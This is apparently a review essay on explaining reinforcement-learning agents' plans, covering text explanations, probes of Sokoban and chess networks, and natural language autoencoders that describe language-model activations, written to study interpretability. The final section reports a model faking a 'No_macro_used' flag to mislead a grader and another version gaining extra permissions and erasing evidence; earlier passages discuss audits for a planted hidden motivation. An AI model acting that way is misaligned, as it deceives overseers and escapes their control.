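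In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how well such texts match the policy. They turned each explanation back into rules, applied the rules to at least 10,000 recorded steps and counted how often the result matched the agent's action. The rules from Hayes and Shah's method matched 43% of the time in a spacecraft-landing game and 72% of the time in a simulation of tilting phone antennas. In two other games the method produced no explanation, because every combination of conditions had occurred and there was nothing to narrow down.

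Terra and colleagues group similar situations, drop rare ones and allow more than two levels per condition. This raised agreement in the antenna simulation to about 80%, and the rules for a game about driving a car up a hill reached 94%. They kept the templates because the three language models they tried for the wording left out some information and got some wrong. The template texts contain nothing made up, but they can be hard to read. The answer to when an antenna will tilt up begins with five conditions joined by "and". It also leaves out the purpose of the tilting.

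Rationale generation, which Ehsan and colleagues introduced in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), produces more natural text but depends on a large collection of explanations written by people. A program trained on these explanations learns what a person would say about a move, so its text can be plausible without being faithful to how the policy chose that move.

Language models have made both approaches easier. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to interpret a user's question, choose a suitable explanation tool and describe its result. Three other projects from 2025 have a language model write the explanation itself, and they differ in the information they give the model.

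### Explaining a simplified copy

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2025) trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, such as "does room (2, 2) contain rubble?" For a given situation, a program extracts the tree's path from the first question to the chosen action and translates it into sentences, which a language model uses to write the explanation.

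The main test was a rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic saves victims. The agents followed hand-written policies, so their real goals were known. Some agents explored every room first, and others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. For each kind of situation, an expert graded 20 explanations written by GPT-4.

The hardest situations were those where both strategies led to the same next move. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time when given the tree's path. With samples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about the behaviour, it was never right, because it assumed that a rescuer would clear rubble first. Even with the path, it named the right destination in only 35% of these cases.

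These scores measure fidelity only to hand-written policies. The true goals of a trained network are unknown, and the tree may reproduce its actions without reproducing the reasons for them. The trees agreed with the original policies on 83% to 100% of actions in the rescue game and on 75% to 78% in two other games. The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action, which removes visible conflicts but doesn't show that the reasons for the action are the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the reasons match.

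A model can predict an agent's next move correctly without identifying the reason for it. Some agents ignored rubble and victims and followed a fixed route. From samples of their behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly in more than half of cases, but it never identified the reason for the move.

In a study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with none, and about as well as with an expert's explanations. How much they liked an explanation did not reliably indicate its accuracy. They liked explanations based on behaviour samples as much as the tree-based ones, and some said in interviews that they preferred a sample-based explanation even though it didn't match the agent's strategy.

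They also couldn't spot invented facts, as their marks for false statements had no significant relation to where those statements were. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented far fewer facts when given the tree's path than when given the alternatives, though they report the rates only in a chart. GPT-4 sometimes invented more when given samples of behaviour than when given no information, apparently because it was more cautious without any.

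### Summarizing what the agent did

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) describes a whole policy instead of one action. A program records 50 episodes and puts every observation and action into words. GPT-4-turbo then writes ten summaries of the recording, and the program keeps one that is moderately similar to the others, to avoid a summary that is too general or too specific.

The researchers tried this on seven agents in simple grid worlds, six of them trained networks and one that acted at random. Six experts watched videos of about two minutes and wrote their own summaries, with three experts for each agent. The generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries. Both figures count partial matches as half.

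The 82% figure measures agreement between observers, not fidelity to the policy. The remaining 18% is not a rate of invention, because it includes partial matches and the language model had 50 episodes to draw on while the experts had two minutes of video. Admoni and colleagues describe inventions as rare. In their example, all the experts rejected a summary's statement that an agent frequently checks for walls around it. Other statements could be checked against the recordings without experts. For example, one summary reported that episodes take 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was about 20.

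In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to a video of selected moments. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, the text gave no significant advantage for any of the three agents tested.

Some participants may have learned something false from the summaries. One summary reported that an agent followed the wall on its right, and a participant praised the text for revealing the strategies and code that the agent was using. But the agent was a trained network that contained no such instruction. The participant mistook a pattern in the agent's movements for the mechanism that produced them.

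### Rewarding explanations that reveal the action

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model that writes the explanations. The model receives the situation and the events before it, but not the agent's decision, so it can't restate the decision and make up a reason. It has to produce reasoning that lets a reader work out what the agent did.

During training, three other language models are given the situation and the explanation, and they estimate how likely each possible decision is. These estimates are noisy, so a further model is trained on them to produce a smoother reward. The explainer's reward is higher the more its text points to the agent's real decision, and each sentence is credited according to how much it raises that decision's score.

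In a test with game agents playing battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the hidden decision correctly from 76.4% of the explanations. It reached 58.2% with an explainer that had only learned to imitate examples, and 64.0% with one trained directly on the three readers' judgements. When the researchers blanked out every explicit statement of the decision, accuracy fell only to 74.3%, so most of the information was in the reasoning. The main evaluation with people used maths problems instead of game moves. Its 45 participants predicted 89.2% of the answers correctly, compared with 63.5% for the next-best method.

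The method measures fidelity to the agent's actions, and participants also rated how logical and how demanding the explanations were. About 60% found this method's explanations the best on both counts. Neither measure covers the reasons for the actions. The main results don't count invented statements, and the reward doesn't penalize an invention that leads readers to predict the right action. If the parcel robot's explainer wrote "The loading bay is flooded, so the robot will fetch the key", every reader would predict the trip to the office, and the explainer would earn the full reward even if the loading bay were dry.

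## Can a game-playing network's plan be read from its internal state?

An explainer that sees only a policy's situation and its moves can invent reasons for those moves. Researchers with access to the network can instead test whether its activations contain a plan. Most of this work uses board games, because their rules are exact and a decoded plan is easy to compare with what the network does next.

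### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all these numbers three times, and each update is called a tick. The agent learned from rewards alone over 250 million steps, without being given a model of the game or a search algorithm. It solves 97.3% of unseen levels.

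The agent solves more of the difficult levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that it uses the time to plan, but its behaviour alone can't show how it plans.

### A small classifier for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores a plan by recording, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

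To find the correct values, the researchers let the agent finish each episode and then labelled the earlier states with what it did later. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe works on a finished network, whereas a belief map has to be recorded during training.

The main probe sees only the 32 activations g that one layer holds for one square. For each value k, it has a vector of 32 weights, wₖ, and computes the score

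lₖ = wₖ · g.

The probe predicts the value with the highest score. With five values, it has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters and uses the same parameters for every square. A larger version also takes the eight neighbouring squares as input and has 1,440 parameters.

For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five values. Each F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it gives that value with the share of that value's true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. The ranges below cover the three layers.

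| What the probe sees | Agent's entry: network | Agent's entry: raw board | Box push: network | Box push: raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| The square and its neighbours | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The raw-board columns are the baseline. The board contains clues about the plan, since a box next to a target will often go straight onto it. If a probe could predict the pushes equally well from the board alone, predicting them from the network's internal state would show nothing about the network. The one-square baseline is weak because one empty square looks like any other. The nine-square baseline is a fairer comparison, and the network's probe still does much better. Adding the neighbouring squares also improves the baseline much more than it improves the network's probe, which suggests that the network stores each fact at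 the matching square.

### Watching the plan change

The probes produce a map of arrows when applied to all 64 squares, and the researchers can draw a new map after every tick. Routes of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several routes grow at the same time.

In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor. Pushing it there would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows led from two boxes to the same target before one box's route switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows moved to a different route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes still followed the old, longer route.

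These are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed, so they illustrate planning better than they prove it. In a broader test of 1,000 episodes, the agent had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows predicted what the agent later did more and more accurately. An explanation generated at the first tick would therefore be wrong more often than one generated after a wait.

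### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. The network might work out where the boxes will go as a by-product, for instance, and choose its moves in some other way. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched whether the behaviour followed. They did this by adding a probe's weight vector to the activations of a square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

If wₖ is the vector for "never", this should make the network treat the square as one that the agent won't enter, or that no box will leave.

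The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short option and the vector for one direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

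| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long walk, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Long walk, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Long box route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Long box route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network with random vectors was sometimes enough to send the agent the long way. Against that baseline, the evidence is strong for walking at every layer and for boxes at layer 3, but modest for boxes at layer 1. Much of the effect on walking came from blocking the short path. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much further for walking than for boxes.

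A further experiment showed that interventions can improve the agent's play as well as damage it. The researchers made 200 levels that the agent always fails without extra thinking time, because its first push blocks a corridor it needs later. Adding one or two arrows to the plan let it solve such levels.

The researchers found similar signs of planning in DRC networks of other shapes and in a ResNet, a common type of network that keeps no state between steps. But all of these networks play Sokoban, where the layout of the network matches the board. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in other environments.

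### Reading the route without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a similar DRC agent in more detail. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, which is a map of the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. They inspected all of the channels by hand and found 59 that hold parts of the agent's route, so anybody who knows what each channel represents can read the plan directly. One of these channels, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will move right.

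When the researchers erased what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

The researchers also edited the agent's plan to try to change its action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe vectors. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems too harsh for the box routes, where the two methods worked almost equally well, but it is a fair warning about the agent's own path.

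They could also trace how the network builds a route. Small sets of weights extend the route one square at a time in the channel's direction. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

The path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because all routes grow at about the same speed and the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. The explanation "I chose this route because it is shorter" would usually predict the agent's behaviour well, but "I chose this route because it was the first one I completed" would be more faithful.

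### Predicting the next five moves

A listener may only want to know what the agent will do next. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared how much the internal states of four Sokoban agents help predict this. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. As a baseline, the predictor received only the board and the agent's current action.

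| Agent | How it works | What the predictor also saw | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned model with a fixed algorithm | The line of moves that the search visited most | From 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a learned model | Every line of moves it tried | Similar gain |
| DRC | Has no explicit model but behaves as if it plans | Its internal state at every tick | Moderate gain |
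| IMPALA | Has no explicit model and shows no sign of planning | One of its late layers | Moderate gain |

Even when predictions used MuZero's plan, about one in eight was wrong. One reason may be that MuZero searches again before each move and can revise its plan. The plan was also unusually easy to read, because the researchers replaced MuZero's usual model with one that predicts the visible board.

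The gain for DRC is not good evidence of a plan by itself, because IMPALA gained too. As Chung and colleagues point out, the hidden state could be a more convenient summary of the board. The gain may have been small because the DRC agent doesn't store its plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 parameters on a whole layer to predict the action a given number of steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes that saw the raw board.

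In a second task, the researchers painted a random floor square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The internal states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help with this prediction. The colour has no effect on the reward, so training put little pressure on the networks to represent it.

For these two agents, the researchers also tried simulation. They trained a model of the game alongside each agent, ran the finished policy in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the learned model was so accurate that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one.

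Chung and colleagues then made the learned model worse by shrinking it, by making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or by displaying the agent up to one square away from its true position. The shrunken model made bad mistakes, such as letting a box pass through a wall. In general, action predictions suffered more when they came from simulation than when they came from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. A search can still find the agent's move if its reward estimates are good, even when its predicted boards are not. But a simulated policy has to react to distorted boards unlike any in its training, so it may do something it would never do in the real game. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

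The two methods also support different claims. Whatever policy the agent uses, even one with no plan, a simulation can justify saying that it will go left, but saying that it plans to go left requires evidence from its internal state.

### When a chess network finds a move but doesn't play it

Chess provides a harder test, with a much larger network built to win games rather than for research. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they used only the network, which has 109 million parameters and proposes a move after processing the board once.

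The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. A probe could predict the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy. To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10, on the square where the second move would land, typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations on squares unrelated to the solution had much smaller effects.

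Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves. The probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and for the fourth move they were only somewhat better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, so the network seems to compare alternatives. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

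Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some of these in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied the network's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the complete network chose a different move.

The look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Probes identified the player's second move in the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and disturbing it still affected the probability of the correct first move. Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they shifted the activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's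 threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

If a program had turned the decoded line into text, the text would have described a sacrifice, but Leela would then have played something safe. The Sokoban probes are less prone to this error because Bush and colleagues trained them on what the agent went on to do, while the chess probes were trained to find the puzzle's solution. A chess probe can therefore show that the network has found a good line, but not that the network will play it. A program could catch a mismatch on the first move by comparing the decoded line with the network's output, but there is no output yet for later moves.

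### From arrows to a sentence

Suppose a Sokoban board has columns A to H and rows 1 to 8, counted from the bottom. There is a box on B3 and a target on D4. The push probe returns "right" for B3 and C3, "up" for D3 and "never" for the other 61 squares. A program could turn this into text in three steps:

1. Start at the box and follow the arrows, from B3 to C3 to D3 to D4.
2. Combine neighbouring arrows that point the same way, which gives two squares right and one square up.
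3. Fill in a template: "I will push the box on B3 two squares right and one square up, onto the target on D4."

The program could then simulate the pushes to check that they are possible. The agent has to stand on A3 to push the box right and on D2 to push it up, so the plan fails if either square is a wall. If the arrow on C3 were missing, the program should report a gap, because filling it in would produce a plausible plan that the probe did not find.

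Gaps and wrong arrows will be common in long routes. With the best single-square probe, about 92% of the arrows for box pushes are right. If the errors were independent, a route of ten arrows would be completely right only 43% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult levels, so the true figure should be higher. Bush and colleagues note that the decoded plans contain more mistakes about the agent's movements than about the boxes, so text that describes only the boxes would be safer.

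Even a correct set of arrows doesn't show which of the four boxes the agent will push first. If two boxes will cross the same square, the probe gives only the next push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network keeps the later push in separate long-term channels, so a program that reads those channels could describe both pushes.

The arrows also leave out the alternatives, because the probe computes a score for every direction but the map shows only the highest. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both in the channels at first, until one suppressed the other. A sentence written afterwards would describe only the remaining route, and one written too early might join the start of one route to the end of the other.

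The sentence also doesn't convey confidence. The arrow is the same whether the chosen direction outscores the next one narrowly or clearly. The program could turn the scores into probabilities and add "probably", but these would measure the probe's confidence in its prediction of the agent's behaviour, not the agent's confidence that its plan will work. The network has a separate output that estimates its future reward, which is closer to a measure of the agent's confidence.

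Finally, a probe can find only what it was trained to find. The researchers inferred from the layout of the level that the arrows switch from the corridor to the longer route because the corridor would trap the agent. It is natural to include that reason in an explanation, but neither of their two probes tests for it. Unlike methods that turn activations into free text, the arrows require a fixed list of concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and a sentence built from arrows would omit whatever those channels represent.

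## Can a language model's unstated plans be translated into text?

A language model can intend to write almost anything, so a fixed list of concepts like the Sokoban arrows would miss most of its plans. Researchers have therefore trained other language models to describe activations in free text. These descriptions can mention things that the activations don't contain.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

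A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a line break. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses the last word of a rhyming line before writing the rest, instead of improvising until it reaches the end and then looking for a word that rhymes.

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced this line, they built a replacement model that imitates the original's calculations using 30 million features, which are units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

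The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model rhymed with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. Steering the model towards "green" worked only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line doesn't rhyme, but it leads sensibly to its last word.

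*What's the plan?* (2026) sets two conditions for successful unwritten planning. The plan must help cause the goal word and must also produce intermediate words that make the goal word more likely. The "rabbit" features met both conditions. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their features may miss some plans.

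A model's activations can contain a readable plan that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models, which kept using the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme. A description of the line-break activation in those models could therefore name the right rhyme without describing what the model uses to choose it.

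Rhymes may also be an unusually favourable case. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead only about as well as guessing from word frequencies.

### Asking a second model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the question contains a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

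h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the other model received, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones, which is close to asking what the other model will write next.

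The oracle was tested on models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The word wasn't in the input, so the oracle couldn't copy it from there. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal state.

Oracles can still fail to predict what a model is about to do. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read the tokens just before a model answered A or B. Its predictions scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle made up numbers.

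Asking an oracle a question can lead it to invent an answer. If an engineer asks "Why is the robot going to the office?", the oracle can give a likely reason without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an oracle they trained did this. The model it was reading had received a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names. Their main method avoids this problem by not asking a question.

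### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the target model:

- The **verbalizer** receives one activation h in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and computes a vector AR(z), its estimate of the original activation.

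Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

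An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each point. Opus had no access to the activations, so its summaries were educated guesses based on the texts. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

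The second stage uses reinforcement learning and repeats four steps:

1. Record a batch of activations from the target model.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector.
4. Reward the verbalizer more the smaller the error is, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error directly.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. By the end, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

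The loss doesn't require a description to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers repeated the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbalizer's text described a verse about an animal, "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". It included possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, including "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer."

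To test whether the rabbit in this text had anything to do with the coming rhyme, they edited the description and used the edit to steer the model:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout.
2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into vectors.
3. They subtracted the first vector from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added this direction to the model's activation h at the line break only, with α setting the strength:

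h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half. Some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an NLA for the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The Opus plan may therefore be in another layer or spread over several tokens.

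The steering result is good evidence that the description picked up something that influences the rhyme before the model writes it. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply make that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a second experiment. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This edit didn't name the new answer, so it is better evidence that the description captured something behind the choice. However, the setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

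The steering seems to have replaced only the goal word and left the model to finish the line however it could. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and if the model had made a new plan for a rhyming couplet, it would have looked for a word that does. So the experiment supports the claim "I will end the line with 'rabbit'", but it doesn't test the reason "because it rhymes with 'grab it'" or any of the other statements in the description.

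### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't test such statements. They imagine a description that first reports that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the first part alone. In that case, deleting the second part would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the reconstruction only to the extent that the new words moved the vector.

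Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot, and a verbalizer describes one of the model's activations as "Locked lab door, key in the office. The robot is avoiding the loading bay because it is slow." The door and the key may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the stated reason for avoiding the loading bay could be false without lowering the score.

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "rabbit" changed the rhyme, but they point out that the evidence came from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that such checks are available where they matter most. Anybody can see whether a line ends in "mouse", but if a model hides its goal, there is no record of the goal to compare a description with.

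An NLA can score well on reconstruction even when almost all of its statements are false. In an experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the warm start used false statements about each text, which Claude had been asked to write. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start, but 99.3% of its statements about the text were false.

The normal NLA did badly too. At the end of training, only 7.6% of its statements fitted the text, down from 21% after the warm start. Both NLAs usually got the last token right, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. A version whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67.

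Training did remove some false content. When the experimenters added a call to destroy Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 training steps. Training is less likely to remove a false statement that varies with the activation, because such a statement can help to tell activations apart, while a sentence repeated for all of them can't. These NLAs were also much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were right.

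*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the same weakness by checking which of two descriptions the reconstructor placed closer to an activation. The activation's own description was closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it was closer than a version with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result could be due to chance. The test treats the verbalizer's original description as true, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. It also covered only claims about the conversation, not what the model was planning.

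### How far the descriptions can be trusted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs confabulate, or invent details, and that training did not reduce the rate. They found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This is some evidence that truth affects the score, but the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims. These findings, too, concern only claims about the input text.

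The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

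In another case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method that traces causes through the network supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone who read only a description from that token could easily have inferred a plan to deceive.

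Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor with an NLA discovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This shows that NLA descriptions can lead to a true explanation, but most attempts failed, and the researchers could grade them only because they had planted the motivation themselves.

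In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make the method more reliable. Their verbalizer for the model Qwen3-8B receives activations from 28 layers and a condensed version of the activations at earlier tokens. In a short final phase of training, another language model rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

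The new reward addresses part of Šekrst and Geld's criticism because it depends directly on whether the claims are true. But the judge checks the claims only against the text and its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, so it still doesn't penalize invented intentions.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that the text can become less useful as reconstruction improves. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to answer maths problems immediately, and the description was scored on whether it mentioned a method the model could plausibly have used. Scores rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving.

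Another of their tests checked whether a description could reveal what caused the model's answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chose that option, a judge had to work out from the description whether the mark was responsible. None of the improvements to the method raised the score on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps.

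*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with thousands of naturally occurring behaviours. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names were a cause.

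The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Claude always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions. The NLA texts usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the texts explicitly connected the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases, so readers would almost always have to infer the causal link themselves.

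### From one word to a sequence of actions

When a model writes a couplet, its plan is a single word, and the next line shows whether the model used that word. An agent's plan may contain many actions, some of which depend on others. None of these studies compares a description of several future actions with what an agent then did.

The closest cases concern the motive for a single action. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable named `No_macro_used=True`. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions presented this variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention a case in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterized the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. These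 accounts are plausible, but they don't show whether an NLA could have listed the steps in advance.

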